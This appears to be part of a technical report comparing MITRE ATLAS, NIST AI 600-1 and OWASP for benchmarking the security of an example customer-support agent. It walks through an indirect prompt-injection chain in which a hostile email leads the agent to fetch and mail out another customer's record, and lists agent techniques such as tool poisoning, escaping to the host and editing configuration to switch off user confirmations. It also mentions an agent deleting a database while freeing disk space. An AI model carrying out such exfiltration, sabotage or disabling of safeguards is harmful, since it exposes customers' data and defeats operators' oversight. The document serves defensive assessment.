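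At least one label also appears to be wrong. Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001) has only the Predictive AI label, although MITRE's description is about stolen logins to agent control panels and customer support systems. The same description refers to cookie theft as AML.T0103, which is Deploy AI Agent, instead of AML.T0113. A team should at least skim the entries that its filter removes.

### The growth of agent techniques since 2025

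Nearly all the agent-specific material is recent. In autumn 2025 MITRE added techniques that it had developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques in this first agent-focused release. Vectra AI dates the release to October, but the 14 entries have a creation date of 30 September 2025, and all of them are still in the file. They cover several stages of an attack:

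- discovering which tools, data sources and triggers an agent has
- corrupting its memory or a long conversation
- changing its configuration
- taking credentials from that configuration or from documents the agent can search
- collecting data through the agent and sending it out with one of the agent's own tools

Of the 27 entries labelled only Agentic AI, 26 date from that day or later. The exception, AI Agent Tool Invocation, dates from October 2023.

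In November 2025 MITRE added techniques for destroying data through an agent's tools (AML.T0101) and for using web pages to lure browsing agents into harmful clicks (AML.T0100). In January 2026 it added one for attackers who launch their own agents inside a victim's systems (AML.T0103). AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) followed in March, and in July MITRE split it into three sub-techniques, based on whether the hostile content is in the tool's description, code or responses.

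That division matters for C1, the unpinned MCP server. A hostile description has to influence the model, whereas hostile code can cause harm without the model reading anything unusual. For example, an email tool might send the requested message and silently copy it to the attacker. MITRE cites the postmark-mcp incident as a case of hostile code, and warns that installed copies may keep misbehaving after the package is gone from the public registry. If the company pins a version that is already hostile, the tool will still leak data even though C1 passes.

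ATLAS grew from 112 techniques and sub-techniques in version 5.0.0 to 178 in July 2026. Cunningham and Dotter credit more than 45 new ones to Secure AI, a project that MITRE started in 2024 and ran with 16 organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and several security vendors. This growth is poor evidence of how quickly attacks are increasing. Splitting one entry into three adds to the total without any new attack, and companies that study agents will naturally submit techniques against agents. The new entries do give testers more precise terms for findings they would previously have put under a vague heading.

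### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026 MITRE used ATLAS to analyse incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team mapped the incidents to tactics and techniques, drew the attack paths and looked for chokepoints, meaning techniques that attackers rely on. Defenders have good reason to start with a chokepoint, because one control there can interrupt many attacks.

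Sundar's announcement doesn't name the new techniques or the chokepoints. The unofficial summary *MITRE ATLAS* puts the number of new techniques at seven and lists a case about OpenClaw control interfaces that their owners had left exposed. MITRE's current file has six entries with a creation date of 30 January 2026, ten days before the announcement:

| Entry | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002) | Gets a victim to use a tool with hostile content or code |
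| Malicious Link (AML.T0011.003) | Gets a user to click a link that leads to the agent or its machine |
| Escape to Host (AML.T0105) | Breaks out of an isolated environment into the computer that runs it |
| Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106) | Uses a software flaw to collect credentials |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) | Uses a software flaw to bypass security features |
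| AI Agent (AML.T0108) | Turns the victim's agent into a channel for remote control |

The seventh may be Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, which the same summary lists for February 2026. The current file no longer has a technique of that name, but a sub-technique from July (AML.T0115.002) covers the same behaviour. Judging by the dates, these entries probably came from the investigation.

Prompt injection, tool calls and configuration changes are plausible chokepoints. MITRE's description of AI Agent mentions all three, and its Escape to Host entry gives the example of an attacker who edits an agent's configuration to switch off safety features or user confirmations. Identifying them as chokepoints is an inference from the wording of these entries, not MITRE's published result.

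By the same reasoning, the example agent's chokepoints are its lookup tool and its mail tool. An attacker can phrase a hostile email in many ways, but every version of the attack has to use the lookup tool to obtain a record and the mail tool to send it.

### The data leak as a sequence of techniques

An attacker might first check whether an agent reads the company's mail. MITRE's entry for Active Scanning (AML.T0006) includes writing to a service address and examining the replies for signs of an agent. The attacker would then prepare the hostile text (AML.T0065). The leak itself can be described in five steps.

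| Step | ATLAS technique | Tactic in this case | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker's email enters the support system as a ticket | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Initial Access | Treat all incoming text as untrusted |
| 2. The agent reads the ticket and follows the attacker's instruction | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Execution | Validate what enters the workflow (AML.M0033) |
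| 3. The agent calls the lookup tool for another customer | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Privilege Escalation | Validate the tool request (AML.M0033) |
| 4. The tool returns that customer's record | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) | Collection | Separate the agent's components so that the tool can't reach the record (AML.M0032) |
| 5. The agent emails the record to the attacker | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Exfiltration | Validate the outgoing message (AML.M0033) |

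The countermeasure for step 1 has no ATLAS number because it is a precaution specific to this company, which cannot close its support address to strangers. The others are general measures that the company still has to make specific, by repairing C3 for steps 3 and 4 and C4 for step 5. Another mitigation, AML.M0035, is to run controlled attacks and fix what they reveal. For tool calls, MITRE recommends testing whether the agent can exceed a user's privileges, then correcting permissions, approval requirements and checks on the tool's inputs.

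MITRE lists which mitigations counter each technique but gives no figure for how well they work. In the entry for AML.M0033, MITRE claims that validation "can prevent" prompt injection. Willison's objection to filters applies to this validation, but not to a server that refuses to return the wrong record, because the server refuses however the attacker phrases the email. A scorecard would list both measures as "mitigation present" unless the tool also recorded what each one does.

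Counting five techniques also overstates how much happened. Steps 3 and 4 describe the same lookup, so the attack consists of one incoming email, one lookup and one outgoing email. The extra detail is useful to an investigator, but the total is misleading because "five techniques detected" could describe this one attack or five unrelated ones.

Three of the five entries date from September and October 2025. A scorecard from the previous summer could have recorded the injection and the tool call, but the theft would have gone under a broader entry, such as LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057).

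### Techniques, weaknesses and risks

The sequence helps separate three things that scorecards often combine. A technique is something an attacker does, such as making the agent email a record (AML.T0086). A weakness is a fault in the deployment that lets the technique succeed, such as a credential that opens every record. A risk is the harm that may follow, judged by how likely and how serious it is. Here, the risk is that the company discloses a customer's personal data, which OWASP lists as LLM02:2026.

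If the company repairs C3, the weakness is gone and the risk is much lower, but the technique still exists. Someone can still send the email, and the model may still follow it and request another customer's record. The server refuses, so the attacker can obtain at most a record that the ticket's own customer was already entitled to see. Testers would report a large improvement if they checked whether the record left the company, but no change if they counted every obeyed instruction as a failure.

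Deployment weaknesses and ATLAS techniques also don't map one to one. The broad credential lets an attacker collect data through the agent or steal it directly with the plaintext copy. Conversely, an attacker could send data out through the mail tool because nobody reviews messages, or because the tool itself is hostile. An engineer can't tell from a "fail" on AML.T0086 which of these to fix. A useful finding includes the technique, the faulty setting and the data at stake. How to match ATLAS entries to OWASP's risks is a separate decision.

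Some techniques do not correspond to any weakness in the company's systems. The Reconnaissance and Resource Development tactics contain 38 of the 178 entries (21%), and many of these describe what attackers read, buy or build elsewhere, such as renting servers or obtaining a language model for their own use. The company cannot prevent these activities by configuring its agent. A tool that measures coverage against all of ATLAS has to mark such entries "not applicable" or "not assessed", and a vendor that reports 100% coverage should explain how it treated them.

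### When an agent causes damage without an attacker

The company can also disclose personal data without being attacked. If two customers have the same name and one writes to ask about an order, the agent might look up the wrong record and reply with the other customer's address and purchases. The data would go out through the same tool, credential and unreviewed email as in the attack.

ATLAS has no natural place for this mix-up. The description of every tactic begins with the words "The adversary is", and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) concerns data that goes to an adversary. Filing the mix-up under that technique would imply an attacker who didn't exist. If MITRE accepted such cases, the maturity label Realized would also no longer mean that an attacker had used the technique. The same problem arises if an agent deletes a database while trying to free up disk space.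 Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) describes the tool call accurately but not the cause.

The catalogue is still of limited use, because investigators can describe which tool acted on which data in its vocabulary, and some of its mitigations work regardless of intent. A server that refuses requests for other customers' records blocks both mistaken and malicious lookups. Limits on steps, tool calls and spending (AML.M0036) would stop an agent that accidentally entered a costly loop. ATLAS cannot be used to record why the agent went wrong, whether through an ambiguous request, a false assumption by the model or a badly chosen goal. OWASP's Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026) fits the mix-up better because it includes damage from ambiguous and unexpected output.

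Treating the agent itself as the adversary works for an outside victim but works badly for the agent's operator. If one company's agent breaks into another company's network, the second company faces an intrusion whatever the operator intended, and its defenders can describe each step with ATLAS or ATT&CK. But Initial Access and Credential Access assume someone who starts outside and has to get in, whereas the operator gave the agent its access. MITRE comes closest to the problem in Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103), where it observes that an autonomous agent means a loss of control "for the adversary" who launched it. ATLAS has no equivalent entry for a legitimate operator who loses control.

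The company may not know at first which case it has. Some hostile instructions take effect only when a later event occurs (AML.T0094), and others remain in an agent's memory across sessions (AML.T0080.000). An agent with such a memory may send the wrong record while answering a harmless message, because of an instruction it received weeks earlier. The company should therefore record "no attacker found", keep the logs that C6 requires, and add ATLAS techniques only if it finds evidence of an attack during the investigation.

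## NIST AI 600-1 as a guide to managing risk

The OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS describe what can go wrong with an AI system. NIST AI 600-1 mainly covers what an organisation should do about it, from setting policies to reporting incidents. It addresses errors as well as attacks, so it applies to the mix-up between two customers with the same name. But most of its recommendations concern people's work, which software cannot check by reading an agent's settings.

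### A profile of the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as a general method for organisations that build or use AI. The method has four functions:

- Govern: setting policies, responsibilities and the level of risk the organisation will accept
- Map: working out what a system is for, who uses it and what could go wrong
- Measure: testing the system and tracking its risks
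- Manage: deciding how to respond to those risks and to incidents

According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the Govern function applies to all stages of an organisation's risk management, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to one system at one stage of its life. At the example company, deciding who may approve a new MCP server is part of Govern. The security team is doing Map work when it records that any stranger can send text to the agent, and Measure work when it sends the agent hostile test emails. Restricting the agent's credential is part of Manage.

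*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) applies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. A profile applies the framework to a particular setting, application or technology. This one describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, then suggests actions to manage them.

### Twelve risks, few of them about security

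The last column of the table shows which of the example agent's eight checks are relevant to each risk.

| Risk | What it covers | Relevant checks |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence | None |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | None |
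| Data Privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | C2, C3, C4 |
| Environmental Impacts | Energy use and other effects of heavy computing | None |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance and overly uniform output | None |
| Human-AI Configuration | People trusting a system too much, too little or as if it were human | C4, in part |
| Information Integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale | None |
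| Information Security | Attacks on AI systems, and AI's help to attackers | All eight |
| Intellectual Property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets | None |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Abusive sexual imagery, including of children | None |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Third-party components that nobody has properly vetted or can trace | C1 |

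Of the 12 risks in NIST AI 600-1, only Information Security is entirely about security. Data Privacy includes the leak of a customer's record, but also the use of personal data in training and a model's ability to infer facts that a person never disclosed. Value Chain and Component Integration would cover a hostile MCP server, along with improperly obtained data and carelessly chosen suppliers. NIST links each risk to one or more characteristics of trustworthy AI, but it links only these three and Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content to "secure and resilient". The entry for that fourth risk discusses people who manipulate a model into bypassing its output controls.

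The eight checks therefore provide some evidence about four risks and nothing useful about the other eight. Failing C4 makes a false or abusive reply more likely to reach a customer, but no setting shows how often the agent writes one. The company would also have to test for bias by comparing the agent's answers to customers who write in different languages and dialects, since NIST notes that language models may perform less well in some of them. A scorecard should mark these risks "not assessed". The company could reasonably call abusive imagery "not applicable" for an agent that only sends text, but somebody has to make that judgment and record the reason.

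The Information Security entry covers two problems that need different tests. Generative AI can help people attack other systems, for example by finding software flaws or writing phishing messages. Attackers can also target the AI system itself, through methods such as prompt injection or poisoning its training data. The hostile email is an example of what NIST describes as indirect prompt injection.

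If the example agent refuses a tester's request to write malware, a tool could record a pass under Information Security even though no one tried to steal a customer's record. A model could also do well on both kinds of test while the company stores its database credential in plaintext. The Information Security row needs at least two parts, one for misuse of the agent against others and one for attacks on the agent and its surroundings.

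### The 212 suggested actions

Secondary sources give different numbers of suggested actions. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, which announced the final version in July 2024, gives "just over 200". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's article from the following month, gives more than 400. The higher number probably comes from the April draft, which had more than 400 actions according to JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*.

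The final text lists 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Each has an identifier that shows its place in the framework. In MS-2.7-007, "MS" means Measure, "2.7" is the subcategory on evaluating a system's security and resilience, and "007" means the seventh action listed there.

Anyone who imports the actions into a tool should check the identifiers by hand, because a program that searches for the usual pattern will make two errors. It will miss the action whose identifier NIST misprinted as "GV4.3--001", and it will include GV-1.1-002, which NIST mentions when explaining the numbering but which is not an action. The program will still count 212 actions, the correct total, because the errors cancel out.

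NIST also tags each action with the risks it addresses. Information Security appears on 51 actions, about a quarter, but a team can't rely on this tag to find the actions it needs. The tag appears on MG-2.2-004, which is about correcting biased content, but not on GV-6.1-007, which is about listing the third parties that can access an organisation's content. That list would include the publisher of the example agent's MCP server if the publisher can access customer records.

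### Four kinds of evidence

To check whether a company has carried out an action, a reviewer can look for a setting, a test result, a document or a decision by a person. Many actions need more than one kind of evidence. The table applies these kinds to five actions and the example company.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.7-007 | Test the system's resilience against attacks, including prompt injection | Test result: how many hostile emails the team sent, to which version of the agent, and how many exposed a record |
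| GV-6.1-007 | List all third parties with access to the organisation's content, and keep a list of approved providers | Document: a current list that includes the model's vendor. Decision: a named person's approval of each provider |
| MG-4.1-002 | Establish, maintain and evaluate monitoring after deployment | Setting: logging is on. Document: who reviews the logs and how often. Test result: a reviewer noticed a simulated leak |
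| GV-4.3-002 | Set the minimum contents of an incident report | Document: a template with fields such as the system, the date, the data involved and the people affected |
| MG-2.4-004 | Set criteria for switching the system off, and review them regularly | Decision: a manager's approval of the criteria. Document: the criteria and the date of the last review |

None of these kinds of evidence is always stronger than the others. A setting is easy to verify and hard to dispute, but it describes only the software. A test result shows how the agent behaved under particular conditions, and it may no longer hold after the vendor updates the model. Documents can describe procedures that nobody follows. A decision shows that someone with authority accepted a risk, though they may have misunderstood it.

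The quality of the evidence also matters. NIST calls tests like those in MS-2.7-007 "red-teaming", a structured exercise in which testers look for flaws in a system. It also suggests recording the instructions given to the testers (MS-2.8-002) and checking that the people who run structured human feedback exercises, which in NIST's terms include red-teaming, do not also develop the same model (MS-1.3-003). A report that contains only "red-teaming completed" satisfies neither suggestion and doesn't show how many emails the testers sent.

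Incident disclosure depends especially on documents and decisions. If the hostile email exposes a customer's record, the company must find out whether the law requires it to notify anyone. NIST suggests reporting incidents in line with such requirements (MG-4.3-003), and gives the US rules on health data breaches as an example. Software could fill in the date and the name of the system, but a lawyer or privacy officer should decide whether the company has a legal duty to report.

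Another suggested action, MG-4.3-002, is to have policies for recording errors, near-misses and negative impacts. Under such a policy, the company could record the agent's mix-up between two customers, which ATLAS doesn't cover. If C4 were in force and an employee noticed the wrong address before sending the reply, the company could record a near-miss and investigate the lookup without having to decide whether there was an attacker.

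### Why a settings file rarely shows that an action was done

Passing a configuration check usually doesn't show that an organisation has carried out an action in NIST AI 600-1, even when the two seem to match. The check examines a property of the software, while the action is something the organisation does. For instance, the example agent passes C6 because it logs what it does, and MG-4.1-002 is about monitoring. A tool could match the two and report "MG-4.1-002: passed" even if nobody had opened the log since the company launched the agent.

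A failed check can be good evidence that the company has not taken a suggested action, whereas a passed check is only part of the evidence that it has. For example, a company whose agent keeps no log is unlikely to be monitoring the agent's tool calls well, although records from the mail server or the database might partly make up for the missing log.

There are exceptions. MG-3.2-005 suggests implementing content filters, and a setting that shows an active filter nearly proves that the company has done so, though not that the filter works. MS-2.7-006 suggests measuring the rate at which an organisation carries out recommendations from security checks. A tool that scans the example agent in January and again in April could calculate this rate directly. If the company has fixed two of the four failures by April, the rate is 50%.

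Scorecard vendors can fairly list NIST's identifiers to help readers find relevant guidance, as long as the report calls the NIST action "related" to the check. But if the tool copies the check's result to the NIST action, an auditor may believe that somebody examined the company's monitoring. A more accurate entry would be "C6 passed; supports MG-4.1-002; log review not assessed".

Adding up the results makes the error worse. NIST explains that not every action applies to every organisation, and that actions for developers may not be relevant to companies that only deploy a system. The example company uses another firm's model, so it has little reason to check that model's training data for duplicates (MS-2.10-003). A score of "60 of 212 actions passed" would still treat the skipped check as a failure. NIST also sets no pass mark for a deployment, but GV-1.3-002 suggests that each organisation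 set its own minimum thresholds and use them when deciding whether to deploy.

NIST is cautious about measurement in general, and warns that current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to the conditions in which people use a system. It advises against judging a system's performance from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments" (MS-2.5-001). It also suggests tracking the risks that an organisation cannot measure numerically, along with the reasons (MS-1.1-009). A scorecard that lists the risks it did not assess and explains why would follow this advice better than a single percentage.

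### What the profile leaves out

A public working group helped NIST prepare the profile and concentrated on four subjects: governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. NIST acknowledges that the profile's actions primarily address these subjects and cover only some of the framework's subcategories. It encourages organisations to also use the actions in the original framework and its Playbook.

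Much of NIST AI 600-1 deals with content provenance, which means tracking where a piece of content came from and how it has changed, for example with a watermark that identifies an image as AI-generated. The word "provenance" appears in 36 of the 212 actions, including four of the nine under Measure 2.7, the security subcategory. These actions could help a news organisation worried about fake photographs, but they offer little protection to a company whose agent can email out its customer records.

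By contrast, NIST AI 600-1 gives almost no attention to agents. The phrase "autonomous agents" occurs once, in MS-2.7-001, in a list of threats and vulnerabilities that also includes data breaches and model theft. That action doesn't explain how to secure an agent, and none of the 212 actions recommends limiting the tools an AI system can call, restricting its credentials or requiring approval before it acts. The closest material is about plugins, which are add-ons that connect a model to other software. GV-4.2-003 suggests including third-party plugins when documenting a system's impacts, and an appendix warns that access control for content from plugins is often "inconsistent or insufficient".

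This leaves C3, the example agent's most serious failure, without a close match. A vendor could place it under MS-2.7-009, which suggests regularly verifying that security measures remain effective, but that action would fit almost any security check. The match would not help the company work out how to repair the fault.

The omission is understandable, since organisations read the profile alongside ordinary security standards. Limiting an account's permissions is an old principle of computer security, a field that NIST describes as mature, with widely accepted practices, and NIST may have seen no need to restate it. NIST also limited the profile to risks with an existing evidence base, excluding speculative risks from more advanced systems, and published the final text in July 2024, four months before Anthropic introduced MCP. Still, the omission makes the profile a poor sole basis for benchmarking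 an agent.

### Its standing in 2026

The profile is voluntary, so a vendor that describes it as a federal requirement for private companies is wrong. NIST wrote it in response to President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not withdraw the profile, and NIST still listed it on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page in June 2026.

In August 2026, NIST still described its revision of the parent framework as in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If NIST makes the same changes to the profile, they will most likely affect the entries on Information Integrity, Environmental Impacts, and Harmful Bias or Homogenization. Information Security has no obvious connection to these instructions,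 but renumbering the framework's subcategories would also affect the profile's action identifiers, since each contains a subcategory number. A scorecard should therefore give the profile's date, July 2024, next to any identifier it uses.

### Later NIST work on AI security and agents

NIST has since started several projects that address security teams' concerns more directly. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) applies a different parent document, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, to AI. Seven of its nine authors work at MITRE, including Marissa Dotter, who co-wrote the announcement about the growth of ATLAS. NIST published this preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, accepted comments until 30 January 2026, and planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026.

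The Cyber AI Profile has three focus areas, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Secure, covers the cybersecurity problems that arise when organisations bring AI into their own systems, and its examples include customer service. The example company would fit there more naturally than under most of the 12 risks in AI 600-1. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* reports that NIST intends organisations to use the new profile together with the AI RMF and the Cybersecurity Framework. KPMG, a consulting firm, also suggests that regulators may use the voluntary profile as a benchmark for a company's diligence, which gives companies a reason to follow the drafts.

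A second NIST project, "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", may be more useful for configuration checks. NIST's *Comment & Save the Date Now!* announced a workshop for 14 January 2026 with updates on the project. Each overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and adapts them to a particular kind of system. SP 800-53 already has a control for limiting an account to the access its task requires, so an overlay could match C3 much more closely than any action in AI 600-1 does.

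NIST has tested how easily attackers can hijack AI agents and has asked the public how to secure them. *NIST AI 600-1* (2026), an unsigned online summary, dates a further initiative at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to February 2026, and reports that NIST had announced no agent extension of the profile by early 2026. A heading such as "NIST AI 600-1: agent security" on a scorecard from that period is the vendor's own, and a buyer should ask which numbered actions it refers to.

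## Matching entries across the three frameworks

The example agent can read every customer record (C3). This fault belongs under Excessive Agency on the OWASP LLM list, helps an attacker carry out at least two ATLAS techniques, and has no close match in NIST AI 600-1. A security team would like to record it once and have software fill in the matching entries from the other frameworks. To do this, the software needs a crosswalk, a table that matches entries in one framework to entries in another. Crosswalks save a lot of reading, but a tool that uses one can report work as done when nobody did it.

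### A risk, a technique and an action

Prompt injection appears in all three documents. OWASP ranks it as a risk (LLM01:2026), MITRE describes it as a technique (AML.T0051), and NIST suggests testing for it (MS-2.7-007). Each entry needs different evidence. The OWASP risk needs an estimate of likelihood and harm, the MITRE technique needs logs that would show any use of it, and the NIST action needs a record of the test.

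Suppose the team sends the agent 50 hostile emails and 30 of them expose another customer's record. Running this test completes the part of the NIST action that concerns prompt injection, but it doesn't reduce the OWASP risk or stop attackers from using the ATLAS technique. Software that treated the three entries as equivalent could mark all of them "passed" because the test was run, even though the agent failed it.

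A row that joins LLM01:2026 to MS-2.7-007 can therefore mean that the action measures the risk. Other rows might mean that a technique can lead to a risk, that an action makes a technique harder to use, or only that a reader of one entry should look at the other. Many crosswalks don't specify which. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for making such tables. They call a table a "concept crosswalk" if it shows only that two entries are related. It can point people to further reading, but they still have to read both entries to work out the connection. Scarfone and colleagues therefore ask mappers to write down who will use the table and why, which kinds of entry it matches, in which direction, and how exhaustive it is.

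NIST IR 8477 also describes a more informative style, in which one entry "supports" another if the first helps achieve the second. The mapper can add that the first entry is one example of how to achieve the second, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. For the example company, action logging (C6) supports monitoring after deployment (MG-4.1-002) as one example of how to achieve it, because the mail server's records could do part of the same job.

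The relationship "supports" doesn't suit an attack technique that leads to a risk, because nobody is trying to achieve the risk. Scarfone and colleagues accept that their styles don't cover every relationship and allow custom ones. A crosswalk between ATLAS and the OWASP LLM list would benefit from a custom relationship such as "can lead to".

Matches between whole frameworks are looser still. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for governing agents that pairs three of the four functions in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with other organisations' methods. For Map, it uses a threat-modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. For Measure, it combines one system for scoring vulnerabilities with another for deciding how to respond, and for Manage it uses the Alliance's guide to red-teaming agents. The pairing is a reasonable way to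 divide up the work, but the paired items aren't equivalent. NIST puts its suggestion to red-team for prompt injection under Measure, not Manage, so a tool that relied on the pairing could file the 50 hostile emails under the wrong function.

Huang and colleagues also claim that writing policy changes and serious incidents to a public ledger "meets NIST AI RMF Govern duties for accountability and record-keeping". The NIST framework is voluntary, so it imposes no duties. The ledger would show that the platform recorded an incident, but not that anyone took responsibility for it.

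### The five set relationships

A third style in NIST IR 8477 uses relationships from set theory. It treats each entry as the set of everything it covers, then compares the two sets. The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a catalogue of controls, which are measures an organisation takes to protect its systems and data. Its *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies this style to NIST AI 600-1. In the table, $A$ is the first entry and $B$ the second. The "superset of" example comes from Scarfone and colleagues, and the others come from the SCF mapping.

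| Relationship | Meaning | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both entries have the same content, though perhaps not the same wording | $A = B$ | MS-2.11-005 and SCF control AAT-10.18, both on limiting AI-generated training data |
| Subset of | $B$ contains everything in $A$, and more | $A \subset B$ | MS-2.11-001, on using benchmarks to measure bias, and AAT-10.8, on assessing fairness and bias |
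| Superset of | $A$ contains everything in $B$, and more | $A \supset B$ | Managing and protecting physical access to assets, and managing physical access to data and devices |
| Intersects with | The entries overlap, but each has content that the other lacks | $A \cap B \neq \varnothing$, $A \nsubseteq B$, $B \nsubseteq A$ | MS-2.7-007, on red-teaming AI, and VPM-10, on red team exercises |
| No relationship | The entries have nothing in common | $A \cap B = \varnothing$ | MS-2.13-001, on the validity of metrics, for which the SCF has no applicable control |

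The mapper also has to choose a rationale, meaning the respect in which the entries are similar. A syntactic rationale compares the entries' wording, a semantic one compares their meaning, and a functional one compares the results of carrying them out. The choice can change the relationship between the entries. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST recommendations on managing identities that differ mainly in that one mentions "users" and the other "individuals". Syntactically the two intersect, but semantically they are equal if both documents use those words for the same people.

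The Secure Controls Framework gives this row for the action on red-teaming:

| NIST action | Rationale | Relationship | SCF control | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-2.7-007 | Functional | Intersects with | VPM-10, Red Team Exercises | 5 |

The two entries overlap because both call for simulated attacks. However, the NIST action includes testing whether people can misuse the AI to attack others, while the SCF control covers attacks on any technology the organisation owns. If the example company hired testers to break into its website, it would have evidence for the SCF control but none for the NIST action. So even when a row is correct, a tool can't simply copy a result from one entry to the other.

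The mapping rates the strength of each relationship from 0 (no relationship) to 10. These ratings record the mapper's judgment rather than a measured share of the content, so a 5 doesn't mean "half covered". They also don't always follow from the type of relationship. One intersecting pair has a strength of 10 (GV-4.2-003 and AAT-07.1), while an action that the mapping calls a subset of a control has only 5 (GV-4.1-002 and AAT-01). Multiplying or averaging these ratings would produce a precise figure without a clear meaning.

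Scarfone and colleagues recommend set relationships mainly for documents that closely resemble each other, such as two versions of one standard, where few pairs of entries only intersect. AI 600-1 and the SCF are less alike, and 36 of the 38 rows on the first page of the mapping have the relationship "intersects with". Those rows can help an SCF user find relevant NIST actions, but they don't show how much of an action a control satisfies.

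The method is also limited for automated checks because Scarfone and colleagues designed it for ideas written in ordinary prose. They excluded individual configuration settings, which machines can record without ambiguity. Matching the spending cap (C5) to Unbounded Consumption links a setting to a prose description, so a person still has to decide how much of the description the setting covers.

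### Why chained matches create false coverage

Developers can avoid some of this work by chaining crosswalks. If one table matches $A$ to $B$ and another matches $B$ to $C$, software can produce a match between $A$ and $C$ without anyone comparing them. The result may be false. Take three small sets:

$$A = \{1,2\}, \quad B = \{2,3\}, \quad C = \{3,4\}$$

$A$ and $B$ share the number 2, and $B$ and $C$ share the number 3, but $A$ and $C$ have nothing in common.

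The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) maps NIST action MS-2.7-007 to two controls, Red Team Exercises and Data Source Integrity (AAT-12.2), the second of which covers protecting source data from accidental or malicious corruption. It labels both matches "intersects with", at strength 5. The match to Data Source Integrity makes sense because the NIST action includes data poisoning among the attacks to test for. But a company can protect its source data without running a simulated attack, and vice versa.

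Suppose the vendor of the example agent's model provides evidence that it protects its training data. A tool records this under Data Source Integrity, follows the first match to MS-2.7-007 and the second to Red Team Exercises, and reports red-teaming as covered. The tool's developer may also have matched MS-2.7-007 to Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026), which is reasonable since the action mentions it. In that case, the tool will report that risk as covered too, even though nobody has sent the agent a hostile email.

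Some chains do guarantee an overlap. If $A$ overlaps $B$, and $B$ lies entirely inside $C$, then whatever $A$ shares with $B$ is also in $C$:

$$B \subseteq C \;\Rightarrow\; A \cap B \subseteq A \cap C$$

The same reasoning works if $B$ lies entirely inside $A$ and overlaps $C$. For example, the mapping treats MS-2.11-005 and AAT-10.18 as equal, so any other entry that overlaps one of them overlaps the other. If the middle entry extends beyond both of its neighbours, the chain doesn't guarantee that $A$ and $C$ overlap. Two subsets of one broad entry can be separate, so chains through broad headings such as "Information Security" are especially unreliable.

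This reasoning also assumes that both tables use the same rationale. If one mapper compared wording and the other compared results, the two relationships describe different things. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that in their "supports" style, $A$ may support $B$ in a different way than $B$ supports $C$. They add that software can't convert "intersects with" into a "supports" relationship, because "intersects with" shows that two entries overlap but not how.

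Even if $A$ and $C$ are guaranteed to overlap, a test result for $A$ can't be assumed to apply to $C$, because the test may have covered a part of $A$ that $C$ lacks. A tool can use chains to suggest matches for a person to check. To measure coverage, the tool should match each piece of evidence directly to every entry that the evidence counts towards.

### OWASP's two crosswalks

OWASP publishes two crosswalks that go further than a vendor's own table. The first is Appendix A of the 2026 LLM list. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP matched the ten risks to nine external frameworks and taxonomies. Cyber Security News names eight:

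- the OWASP agentic list and OWASP's list of data security risks in generative AI
- MITRE ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, a catalogue of weaknesses in software and hardware
- NIST AI 600-1 and its parent, the AI Risk Management Framework
- the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance

Two of these are OWASP's own lists, so "external" is a loose description. Including CWE is useful because it adds weaknesses to the risks and techniques. An engineer who reads that a finding concerns Excessive Agency still has to work out which fault to fix, and a CWE entry may describe that kind of fault.

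The second is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, dated 1 September 2026. It matches 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU AI Act. OWASP suggests using it to find controls for a particular risk and to assess gaps in coverage. The example company could use it to find out quickly what an auditor working from another standard might ask about prompt injection.

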